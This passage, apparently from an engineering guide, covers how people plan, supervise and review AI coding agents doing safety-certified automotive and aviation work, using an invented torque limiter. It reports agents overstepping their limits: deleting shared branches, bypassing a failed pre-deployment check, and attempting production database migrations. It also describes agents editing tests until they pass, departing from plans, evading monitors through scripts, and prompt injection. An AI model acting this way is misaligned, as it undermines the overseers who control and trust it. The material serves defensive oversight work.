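### What a plan has to contain

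Developers of ordinary software already write fairly detailed plans for their agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work and analysed 102 Reddit threads for *The Work Behind Delegation*. One developer described writing a "change contract" that lists "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". Another wanted to be sure the agent "doesn't make up criteria or change criteria as it goes".

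In certification, the plan also has to identify the exact versions of the documents behind the work, because the evidence must trace back to them. DO-178C and ISO 26262 do not say what an agent's plan should contain, so this list is an engineering judgement:

- Goal: what the agent should achieve, and what it must leave alone.
- Controlled inputs: the documents and files the agent will work from, each with its version number.
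- Ordered steps: what the agent will do, in what order, and what it will read and produce at each step.
- Tools and permissions: which tools the agent may call, and where it may write.
- Assumptions: what the plan takes for granted, such as how often a sensor can deliver a reading.
- Affected work products: everything the change could make wrong, including items the agent will not edit.
- Hold points: steps beyond which the agent may not go until a named person has approved.
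- Acceptance criteria: the results that will count as success, fixed before work starts.

It is hard to judge how detailed a plan should be. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found that agents often miss what seems obvious to a person, and several split tasks into small pieces they could test separately. A step in a plan is detailed enough if a reviewer could see an error in it. "Update the tests" could describe good or bad work, whereas "write the tests from version 6 of the requirement" names a source the reviewer can check.

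### How it fits under the plans an authority has seen

An applicant in aviation already has a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and four other plans, which cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. These plans apply to a whole project, while an agent's plan may cover one afternoon's work and would not normally go to the certification authority.

An agent's plan has to agree with the project's plans. If the verification plan says that engineers will derive tests from requirements, an agent's plan to derive them from code would break a commitment to the certification authority, even if the engineer who approves it sees no harm in it. A reviewer therefore needs to know the project's plans as well as the code.

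The project's plans also define transition criteria, the conditions for moving from one activity to the next. For example, coding may begin only after someone has reviewed the requirements. These transitions are natural hold points for an agent, which could otherwise go from requirement to finished tests in ten minutes.

In automotive work, the safety plan has a similar role. ISO 26262 also requires an impact analysis for each change request, to identify the affected work products. If the agent's plan has no such analysis and nobody has done one separately, the team has missed a required step.

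### A flawed plan for the torque limiter

In the invented example from earlier, a new motor builds up torque faster, and the limiter must now correct excess torque within 50 milliseconds instead of 100. Suppose the agent proposes this plan:

Goal: reduce the limiter's response time from 100 to 50 milliseconds.

Inputs: hazard analysis, version 3; requirement TL-12, version 5; limiter source code, release 2.3.

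1. Change the time in TL-12 to 50 milliseconds.
2. Change the code to read the torque every 10 milliseconds instead of every 20. Keep the rule that the limiter acts after three readings above the margin.
3. Write new tests from the revised code.
4. Run the tests in the simulator and correct the code until they pass.
5. Update the trace links and report that the job is complete.

Acceptance criterion: all tests pass.

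The plan looks competent because it deals with the detection time, which is now at most 30 milliseconds and leaves 20 milliseconds to reduce the torque. A reviewer using the list above would quickly see that the plan lists no permissions, assumptions or hold points, but three other faults take more thought to find.

The plan relies on an outdated hazard analysis, version 3, which describes the old motor and justifies a limit of 100 milliseconds. Version 4 covers the new motor and justifies 50 milliseconds. The agent has the right figure only because the engineer typed it into the request. If the agent also sets up the simulator from version 3, the simulated torque will rise too slowly, and the limiter could pass its tests but fail in the car. A reviewer can't spot this fault from the plan's wording, so someone has to compare the version numbers with the database, which a short script could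 do every time.

The tests come from the new code, so they will tend to pass even if that code is wrong. Step 4 makes this worse because the agent can edit the tests, and the only acceptance criterion is that they pass.

The plan has no step for checking what else the change affects. The limiter will run 100 times a second instead of 50, on a processor that it shares with other functions, and one of those functions might now miss its deadline. The new timing also weakens the protection against noise. Three readings now span 20 milliseconds instead of 40, so a 25-millisecond burst of electrical noise that could affect at most two readings before can now affect three and trigger the limiter. A missing step is probably the hardest fault to find, since all the steps that are in the plan are reasonable.

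### The corrected plan

The goal is for the system with the new motor to bring excess torque back within 20 newton metres of the driver's request in 50 milliseconds. That margin and all other functions must stay unchanged.

The agent's inputs are version 4 of the hazard analysis, version 5 of requirement TL-12, release 2.3 of the limiter source code, and version 1 of the simulator model of the new motor. The agent stops if any of these changes.

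Permissions: read all project files; write only to a draft area.

Assumptions: the sensor can deliver a reading every 10 milliseconds, and the processor has enough spare capacity.

1. Check both assumptions, and list every function and work product that the change could affect. Hold point: the safety engineer approves the list.
2. Draft version 6 of TL-12. Hold point: the owner of the requirement approves it.
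3. Write tests from version 6, in a separate session without access to the code. Hold point: a second engineer approves the tests and locks them.
4. Revise the code, run the locked tests and keep the log of every run.
5. Repeat the existing tests of every function on the approved list, and measure the processor load.
6. Draft the trace links and submit everything for output review.

Acceptance criteria:

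- The limiter meets the 50-millisecond limit in every run, in forward and reverse, wherever the excess begins between two readings.
- It does not react to noise bursts of up to 15 milliseconds, the longest that engineers have recorded from this sensor.
- Every function on the processor still meets its deadline.

The corrected plan takes more of people's time because three of them have to stop and read something. Adding more hold points would not necessarily make it safer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. The plan's three hold points come where an error would spread into later work, and the agent can compile and test freely between them.

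### Do people notice a bad plan?

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment on everyday tasks. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding four outliers and those who failed an attention check. Each participant used an LLM agent to do six simulated tasks. The agent's initial plans were flawed for three of the tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip).

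Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Participants received a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

Most people trusted the flawed plans, including 79% to 97% of those who could not edit them, depending on the plan. Being able to edit the plans didn't significantly improve people's judgement of them on any task, and made it worse on the alarm task. Average plan quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it.

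The fall in average quality is weaker evidence against editing than it seems, because the three correct plans already scored 5 and editing could only lower their scores. Editing improved one flawed plan from 2.0 to about 2.4. That plan had put two currency transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result on this task without editing, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit did. The plan for the repair booking also needed correction, but it got slightly worse on average.

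Checking each action helped most with the trip. The agent's plan was correct, but it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When the agent acted alone, 3% to 6% of people got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could intervene. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this error, because it arose during execution.

The participants were members of the public supervising an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. An engineer who knows the torque limiter should do better than someone seeing a plan for a stranger's credit card for the first time. Still, the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible, and current models write more plausible plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It would be sensible to have reviewers work through a checklist rather than ask them whether they trust the plan. A second person should also check any edits, since a reviewer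 can make a good plan worse.

### Checking a plan with formal methods

Software can check some properties of a plan more consistently than people can. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a plan against written policies before the agent calls any tool.

To set it up, people supply the policies and a description of each tool. An LLM translates these into formal specifications, which people check and correct. Each tool gets a contract that states what must be true before the tool runs and what will be true afterwards.

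The agent writes its plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a set of stages connected by tool calls, with conditions called guards that determine which branch the agent may take. In one example, an airline's agent looks up a reservation and calculates how long ago the customer booked. It cancels the reservation if the customer booked 24 hours ago or less, and otherwise refuses.

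Soteria then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three properties. In the formulas, Σ(s) stands for everything known when the plan reaches stage s.

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's contract. If g is the guard and P is what the tool requires, then Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. What is known at that stage, together with the guard, must guarantee that the tool's requirement holds.
- The plan cannot get stuck. At every stage with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ), so at least one branch must be open. A plan that says what to do if the tests pass, but not if they fail, would be rejected here. Every stage must also be reachable.
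- Every possible path through the plan obeys the policies.

The airline plan fails the third check because it doesn't confirm that a trip is unflown before cancelling it. The policy forbids cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. The specification therefore requires that for every cancellation c there is a check c′ such that c′ ≺ c (c′ comes before c), both concern the same reservation, and c′ returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the reason to the agent, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and relies on a monitor that blocks forbidden tool calls during the run.

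### What the Soteria results show

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 involved airline reservations, 114 involved retail orders, and 43 involved files, documents and a command line. They used four language models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 4.6, and compared Soteria with three existing safety systems and an agent with no safeguards.

Soteria had 100% conformance, meaning that no run broke a specification, while the best result for any alternative was 93%. Its rate of completing tasks without a violation was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model and the type of task. The largest gain was on retail orders with Claude Opus 4.6, where the rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

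Most of the improvement in conformance came from the monitor. In a separate test on the airline tasks, the team added the parts of the system one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unchecked plan gave 74% conformance, formal checking raised this to 80%, and the monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, conformance rose from 54% to 56% with formal checking, to 58% when the planner could reuse verified sub-plans, and to 100% with the monitor. Checking the plan achieved little without also checking the actions, because an agent can still depart from a verified plan.

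The 100% conformance figure also needs some care. The monitor blocks any call that would break a specification, and the team measured conformance against the same specifications, so the design more or less guarantees a perfect score. The team also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. Conformance also doesn't imply success, since Soteria broke no rules on the file and document tasks but completed only 9% to 19% of the work.

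Soteria has two main limits. People have to validate its specifications by hand, which took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks, and an aircraft project has far more rules than an airline's refund policy. Soteria also depends on accurate tool descriptions. If a database tool is described as returning the current hazard analysis but sometimes returns a stored copy of the previous one, the verifier will approve a plan that uses the wrong version.

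Nobody has reported using Soteria on certification work, but a similar check could be applied to the torque limiter's plan. It could require the agent to confirm that every input is current, which would catch the outdated hazard analysis. It could also make the agent wait for an approved requirement before writing any test and an approved impact analysis before changing the code, and forbid the test-writing session from opening the code. A person would still have to judge whether the impact analysis had left out the effect on noise, because the check could not detect that.

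### Can an LLM write the rules?

Validation by hand matters because LLMs do not translate written rules reliably. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, and consider translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The rest could lead a verifier to approve a plan against the wrong rule. Soteria uses a different language, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they are a good reason to have an engineer read every formula.

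The survey also covers a study in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's better results may come partly from giving a blocked agent a checked plan to return to.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty, because each claim depends on one or two studies in a narrow domain. Only one person did the original screening for their survey, and a repeat search found ten relevant studies that the first search had missed. Formal plan checking is promising, but a team should not yet assume that published figures will hold for its own work.

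### Does the agent follow the plan?

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. They judged the output partly by how good the plan looked, which is much easier than reading the code. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between.

The study shows that experienced developers take this shortcut, but it can't show how common the habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks, for which the shortcut does less harm. Larger experiments show why developers shouldn't take it.

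In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix reported software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and check the fix with tests. The researchers measured how many of the planned phases each run included, whether they came in the right order, and whether the agent added others. An agent that only found the code and then fixed it had covered half the plan.

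How closely agents followed the plan depended heavily on the model. When the researchers added two rounds of existing tests to the plan, Devstral-small carried out about 95% of the phases on average, and DeepSeek-V3 carried out fewer than 60%. Agents also changed the order of the steps. Devstral-small often wrote the test that reproduces the bug before fixing it, even when told to fix the bug first. That was arguably better engineering, but the torque limiter's plan depends on the order of its steps, and an agent that reorders them could undo the reviewer's correction.

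Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, probably because the original instructions get lost among file contents and error messages during a long run. Agents did worse with a plan that lacked an important phase than with no plan at all, so a reviewer who deletes a step that looks unnecessary may do more harm than if they had never seen the plan.

The models were mostly small or old, and newer ones may follow plans more closely. But *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that three widely used coding agents had a similar problem with written project instructions, with mean compliance of 59.8% across 2,053 instructions. Agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never, so a team can find out which of its own instructions an agent ignores by trying each one a few times.

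### What approval establishes

An approved plan records that a named person accepted the inputs, method, limits and acceptance criteria before work began. Whoever later reads the run's log can compare it with the plan. The plan also makes it harder to relax the criteria after a disappointing test, as long as the plan is under version control and the agent cannot edit it.

Approving a plan does not verify what the agent later produces. DO-178C's verification objectives apply to the requirements, code and tests themselves, so an approved plan does not reduce the review they need. Under ISO 26262, plan review could support a claim of TD1, because that rating covers preventing errors as well as detecting them. But agents often depart from their plans, so the claim would need controls outside the model, such as locked test files and a database that blocks edits until the right person has approved.

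Approval also covers only the plan and inputs that the person saw. If the safety engineers issue version 5 of the hazard analysis while the agent is revising the limiter's code, the approved plan is out of date again. The agent should stop until someone checks whether the 50 milliseconds still holds.

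## What should a person supervise while the agent works?

A person approving a plan cannot know what the agent's tools will return. In step 5 of the torque limiter's corrected plan, for example, the agent measures the processor load. If the measuring tool crashes and leaves an empty file, the agent may read this as a load of zero, record that every function on the processor meets its deadline, and move on to the trace links. It would have followed the plan, but its final report would rely on a measurement that never took place. DoW's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for software teams at the US Department of War, warns that such an error can pass through several steps before anyone notices, because each later agent treats it as valid input.

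Agents also change their steps when something gets in the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another case, a check failed before a deployment, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. A reviewer would probably have approved both plans, since "tidy the branches" and "deploy the new version" are reasonable steps.

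Checks made before an agent acts can miss problems that arise during the task. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots. When conditions drifted during a task, robots without monitoring always carried on unsafely, and monitoring cut the rate to 22%. Methods that only filtered actions beforehand detected nothing once an action was under way. These results are only a rough guide for an agent that edits documents, which is very different from a robot, but its surroundings can also change while it works.

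### Three arrangements

A person can approve every action, approve at hold points, or monitor the run with the power to stop it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, distinguishes a gatekeeper, whose approval the system needs to proceed, from a supervisor, who can interrupt it.

Approving every action is slow and can hide repeated failures, even though it sounds safest. If the torque limiter job takes 300 actions and the engineer spends 20 seconds on each, approvals alone take 100 minutes. The engineer also sees only one command at a time. A request to run a simulator test looks harmless because nothing in it shows that the agent has already run the same test four times and failed twice.

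At a hold point, the person judges a finished piece of work, such as the draft of requirement TL-12, and can take ten minutes over it. This works only if the agent's mistakes between hold points stay contained, so the corrected plan lets the agent write only to a draft area. The person sees the result but usually not the steps that led to it, so here too they can miss that a test passed only on the fifth attempt.

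Monitoring lets the agent work freely while an engineer follows its actions on a screen. The engineer can notice a repeated test, for example, and stop the run. But long runs are dull to watch, and some actions happen too fast to stop. An agent can overwrite a requirement in under a second, so the engineer can only reverse the change afterwards.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Most of the data on approvals come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were promoting automatic approval when they published the data, so they had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

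According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers on a brake controller should do better. But it would be optimistic to expect them to catch nearly everything, or to be as careful with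 the fiftieth prompt as with the first.

Anthropic also reports that its automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so it let 116 through. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people stop and think when a decision seems worth making, which favours a few hold points over hundreds of prompts. It does not show that they find the faults in plans, because a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else.

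Permission prompts also lead users to turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python script can do almost anything the user can, so this gives the agent nearly complete freedom while the settings still appear to restrict it.

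As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as active monitoring. But users interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and the data cannot show how many mistakes they missed.

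### A rule for choosing

Certification teams cannot simply copy the habits of ordinary developers. In the same study, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By that standard, overwriting an approved safety requirement counts as reversible even if another team has already worked from the wrong version, because the database keeps the old text.

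Before the run, a team can therefore ask three things about each kind of action:

1. Can the team undo it completely, including whatever other people have done with the result?
2. Does it change a controlled record, meaning an item under configuration management that others rely on or that may serve as evidence?
3. Would a later check that does not depend on the agent catch an error before anyone relied on it?

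The agent may act while a person monitors if the team can fully undo the action, the action changes no controlled record, and a later check would catch an error. A named person should approve an action beforehand if it changes a controlled record or the team cannot fully undo it. If an action is reversible and changes no controlled record, but no later check would catch an error, the team should add a check or make the step a hold point.

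Approving every action makes sense only when nearly every action would need a hold point anyway, such as during a short session on a live test rig where one wrong command could damage the motor.

This rule is an engineering judgement and does not come from DO-178C or ISO 26262. DoW guidance for military software is similar. It lets an agent run commands in a restricted environment and propose a change to the shared code, but a person decides whether to merge the change, and production deployments need human authorisation. Anthropic lets Claude Code read and edit files within a project without a check, on the grounds that people can review the edits through version control.

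Applying the rule to the torque limiter gives these results. A branch is a separate working copy of the code, and a baseline is a fixed set of versions the team uses as its official reference.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Controlled record? | Would a later check catch an error? | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | Nothing to undo | No | Yes, if a script compares version numbers | Allow and log the versions |
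| Editing a branch | Yes | Not until someone merges it | Yes, in tests and output review | Allow and monitor, with the approved tests locked |
| Changing a safety requirement | The text, but not work based on it | Yes | Probably not, because the tests follow the requirement | Hold point for the requirement's owner |
| Closing a review finding | Yes, if someone thinks to reopen it | Yes | Probably not, because the finding leaves the open list | A person closes it, and the agent may only propose |
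| Releasing a baseline | Not once others have built on it | Yes | Too late for those who already use it | A person releases it, and the agent has no permission |

Reading is the least risky action, but it can still cause harm. A supplier's document could contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent might then do something nobody asked for, so the person monitoring should watch what it does after it opens outside material.

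Closing a finding is risky because it looks like clerical work. Suppose a reviewer has recorded that no test covers reverse driving. The agent adds a test called "reverse" but leaves the torque positive, so the test repeats the forward case and passes. If the agent then closes the finding, the only reminder of the gap disappears. DoW likewise wants a person to decide on each finding from an AI security scan before anyone closes it.

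When an agent proposes a change to a requirement, the requirement's owner should see the old and new text side by side and approve that exact change, because a vague approval is easily read as covering more than the owner intended. An earlier version of Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said, or an earlier approval, covered the action. "Approved: TL-12, draft 6.2, for the new motor only" is much harder to misread in this way than "Go ahead with TL-12".

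Hold points stay rare only if the agent can do its routine work inside a sandbox, a restricted space where it may work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, which would take four hours at 20 seconds each. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by adding a scratch folder or allowing one specific command.

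### Rules that software enforces

In another case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent took more initiative than the user intended and attempted migrations (changes to how a database is organised) on a production database. A team should assume that any model may sometimes overstep in this way and, as Nannini and colleagues recommend, enforce its limits outside the model. If the torque limiter's agent must not release a baseline, its account should not have permission to do so.

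Fixed permissions are too coarse for some actions, though. The agent has to change code, but whether it may make a particular edit can depend on the file and on what has happened so far. Software that checks each action against written rules can take both into account.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for these rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider. A rule for the torque limiter might read:

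```
rule @protect_safety_requirement
trigger
    WriteRequirement
check
    is_safety_requirement
    !is_in_draft_area
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent writes to a requirement, the software checks whether it is a safety requirement and lies outside the draft area (the exclamation mark means "not"). If both are true, the agent has to wait for a person. Engineers must also write a short program for each condition, and the rule only covers what those programs detect. If the program behind "is_safety_requirement" looks for an ASIL tag, the agent can change a safety requirement that somebody forgot to tag without waiting for a person.

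Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories to test rules meant to stop unsafe code. They report that the rules stopped it in over 90% of cases. In their detailed results, however, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The higher figure apparently leaves out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw, which gives 333 of 364, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

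In a second test, a simulated household robot completed none of its hazardous tasks under the rules, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took about three milliseconds or less. These are good results, but the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and an engineer starting a new project has no such descriptions of what the agent will get wrong.

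Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code it had not seen. Some failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent dangerous pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A machine-written rule for the torque limiter might similarly protect TL-12 by name and leave TL-13 unprotected, so a person should review such rules before relying on them.

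AgentSpec's conditions can take earlier steps into account, but its published examples mostly concern the action at hand. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", make the earlier steps central. They define a rule as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is what the system knows about other agents' work. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. One of their examples applies to high-risk agents and blocks any external action if the path contains no human approval. The same form suits the hold point in step 1 of the torque limiter's plan:

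π = 1 if s\* edits the limiter's code and P contains no approval of the current list of affected functions; otherwise π = 0.

The agent may make the edit only after the approval. Σ is useful when others are working at the same time as the agent. For example, if the safety engineers issue version 5 of the hazard analysis during the run, a rule that uses Σ can stop the agent from continuing with version 4.

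Kaptein and colleagues describe a product by Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, but they report no experiments on how well it works. They acknowledge that its scores are not yet true probabilities. This matters because the framework combines the scores of all rules as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), the chance that an action breaks at least one. Ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single rule would block. For certification work, rules that give only 0 or 1 are easier to defend. They also resemble the constraints that Soteria checks in a plan before the run.

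A rule in either style can require an approval to exist, but it cannot ensure that the approver read the document, that 50 milliseconds is the right limit, or that the list of affected functions is complete. It also applies only to actions that the software can observe. If the agent writes a script that connects directly to the requirements database, the software may register one permitted action, "run script", while the script changes 40 requirements. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend restricting code execution at the infrastructure level. In this case, the agent's account should have no write access to the approved requirements.

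### The record of a run

Supervision leaves no evidence unless someone keeps a record of it. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, notes that ordinary security logs show that a file changed but seldom why. The company therefore also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and which network connections the system allowed or blocked. For certification work, a record from which someone else could reconstruct the run needs at least the following:

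- Model and version: the exact model, its settings, and the version of the program around it.
- Prompts: the engineer's request, the standing instructions, and every later correction.
- Inputs: each document and file the agent read, with its version number.
- Tool calls: every command in order, with its time and full result, including failed tests and blocked attempts.
- Changes: the text before and after each edit, and the action that made it.
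- Approvals: who approved or refused what, when, and what they saw on the screen.
- Reasons: why the person decided as they did, and why the agent said it took a step.

When several agents share a job, DoW also wants each action logged with the original objective and the agent that gave the instruction. If software enforces rules, the record should include the version of the rules in force. Kaptein and colleagues want the same inputs to always produce the same decision, so that an auditor can recompute the decision and see why the system allowed an action.

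When an engineer writes "approved because the longest recorded noise burst is 15 milliseconds", a colleague can check that reason. An agent's stated reason is less useful because it is only a claim about how the agent chose the step. The record shows what happened in a run only if the agent had no means of editing it, and it doesn't make the run repeatable.

Nobody will read every line of a 300-action run, but an engineer can search the record for tests the agent ran more than once, actions a rule blocked, edits made after an approval, and tools that returned nothing. The last search would find the empty processor-load file.

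## How should a person review what the agent produced?

The work products can be wrong even when the record of the run is flawless, so a person still has to read them. The reviewer should start with the hazard analysis, because all later work depends on its ratings. Researchers have also tested LLMs on hazard analysis at a fairly large scale, so the reviewer can know in advance where the errors tend to be.

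### Good descriptions, unreliable ratings

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in industrial automotive projects. All concern unintended drive force or torque, the hazard that the invented torque limiter guards against. Each case describes a driving situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the position of other road users. The model has to describe what could happen and who could be hurt, then rate the three factors that determine the ASIL: severity, exposure to the situation, and controllability, meaning how well people could avoid the harm. Certified safety engineers produced the original analyses, and two engineers reviewed each case again for the benchmark.

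Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered the 1,000 cases set aside for testing. Under both prompting methods, the models saw the same three solved examples, but one method had them answer directly and the other had them write out their reasoning first.

The models identified the people at risk well, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1 when they answered directly. Their descriptions of the hazardous event matched the engineers' much less closely, with no model scoring above 0.20. Wu and colleagues call the models generally good at both tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the second result. Another LLM did the scoring, but its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on 180 outputs.

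For the ASIL itself, the best result was a macro-F1 of 0.261. This measure starts from two shares for each rating. Precision (P) is the share of the model's "ASIL B" answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true ASIL B cases that it finds. They combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores across all ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. Suppose 60 of 100 hazards are QM, the rest are ASIL A, B or C, and a model answers QM every time. It is right in 60% of cases, but its F1 is 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three ratings, so its macro-F1 is only 0.19. GPT-5.5, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.261, chose the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases.

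Controllability was the weakest of the three ratings. A simple rule beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method, using only whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was within the safe distance.

The models made the most dangerous error more often when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered directly, they wrongly rated 14.9% of the ASIL A to C cases as QM, which would leave the hazard to ordinary quality management. When they reasoned first, that share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest rating in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A reviewer should not treat a long, orderly argument as a sign that the rating is right. Reasoning did help the models estimate how quickly a car must react to the fault, but the smallest average error was still about 314, apparently in milliseconds, and the torque limiter has only 50 milliseconds.

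Wu and colleagues also read representative errors and found two recurring kinds. First, the model left out details that affect the danger. For example, the engineers had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model described a straight road and gave no distance. Second, the model misjudged controllability. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The engineers rated this simply controllable (ASIL B), while the model rated it difficult to control (ASIL D). Overrating a hazard in this way causes unnecessary work but does not leave the hazard underprotected.

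The study covers one class of malfunction, so the models might do better or worse on brakes or steering. It also tested models responding to a prompt without tools. An agent that could calculate stopping distances or look up earlier analyses might make fewer of these mistakes.

### What one wrong class does to the ASIL

Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, a report for the US road safety regulator, reproduce the ISO 26262 rating table from the standard's final draft of 2011. This is the part for S3, the class for life-threatening and fatal injuries:

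| Exposure to the situation | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low probability | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

In the full table, the ASIL depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Rating any one of the three a single class too low therefore lowers the ASIL by one level.

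Becker and colleagues considered unintended acceleration at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. They rated it S3 and E4, with C3 for a rear-wheel-drive car and C2 for a front-wheel-drive one. Suppose the maker of the torque limiter plans a front-wheel-drive version of its car and has an agent draft the hazard analysis. The correct ratings are S3, E4 and C2, which total 9 and make the hazard ASIL C. If the agent writes C1 because "the driver can brake", the total is 8 and the hazard drops to ASIL B.

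Several protections would then weaken. At ASIL C, the standard requires someone from another team to carry out the functional safety audit and assessment, while at ASIL B it only recommends them. In Becker and colleagues' example requirements, engineers must check that redundant parts cannot fail from a common cause, but only at ASIL C and D. Without this check, the car could have two torque sensors that share a power supply and fail together. One controller can also regularly send another a set of test inputs and check the response, but engineers tend to reserve this technique for ASIL C and D.

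The inspection of safety requirements and the confirmation review of the hazard analysis would stay as strict as before. The confirmation review is probably the best remaining chance to catch the wrong class, because the requirements, code and tests that follow would all be consistent with ASIL B.

A hazard takes the highest ASIL it has in any driving situation. A wrong class in a mild situation may therefore not affect the result, but misrating or omitting the worst situation lowers it. The reviewer can't look up the right class. Becker and colleagues found no public statistics on controllability, and their analysts disagreed about exposure and controllability.

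### Scenarios to accept or reject

An agent can also suggest hazards and leave the ratings to people. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that does this for flight operations. HaGen uses NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff.

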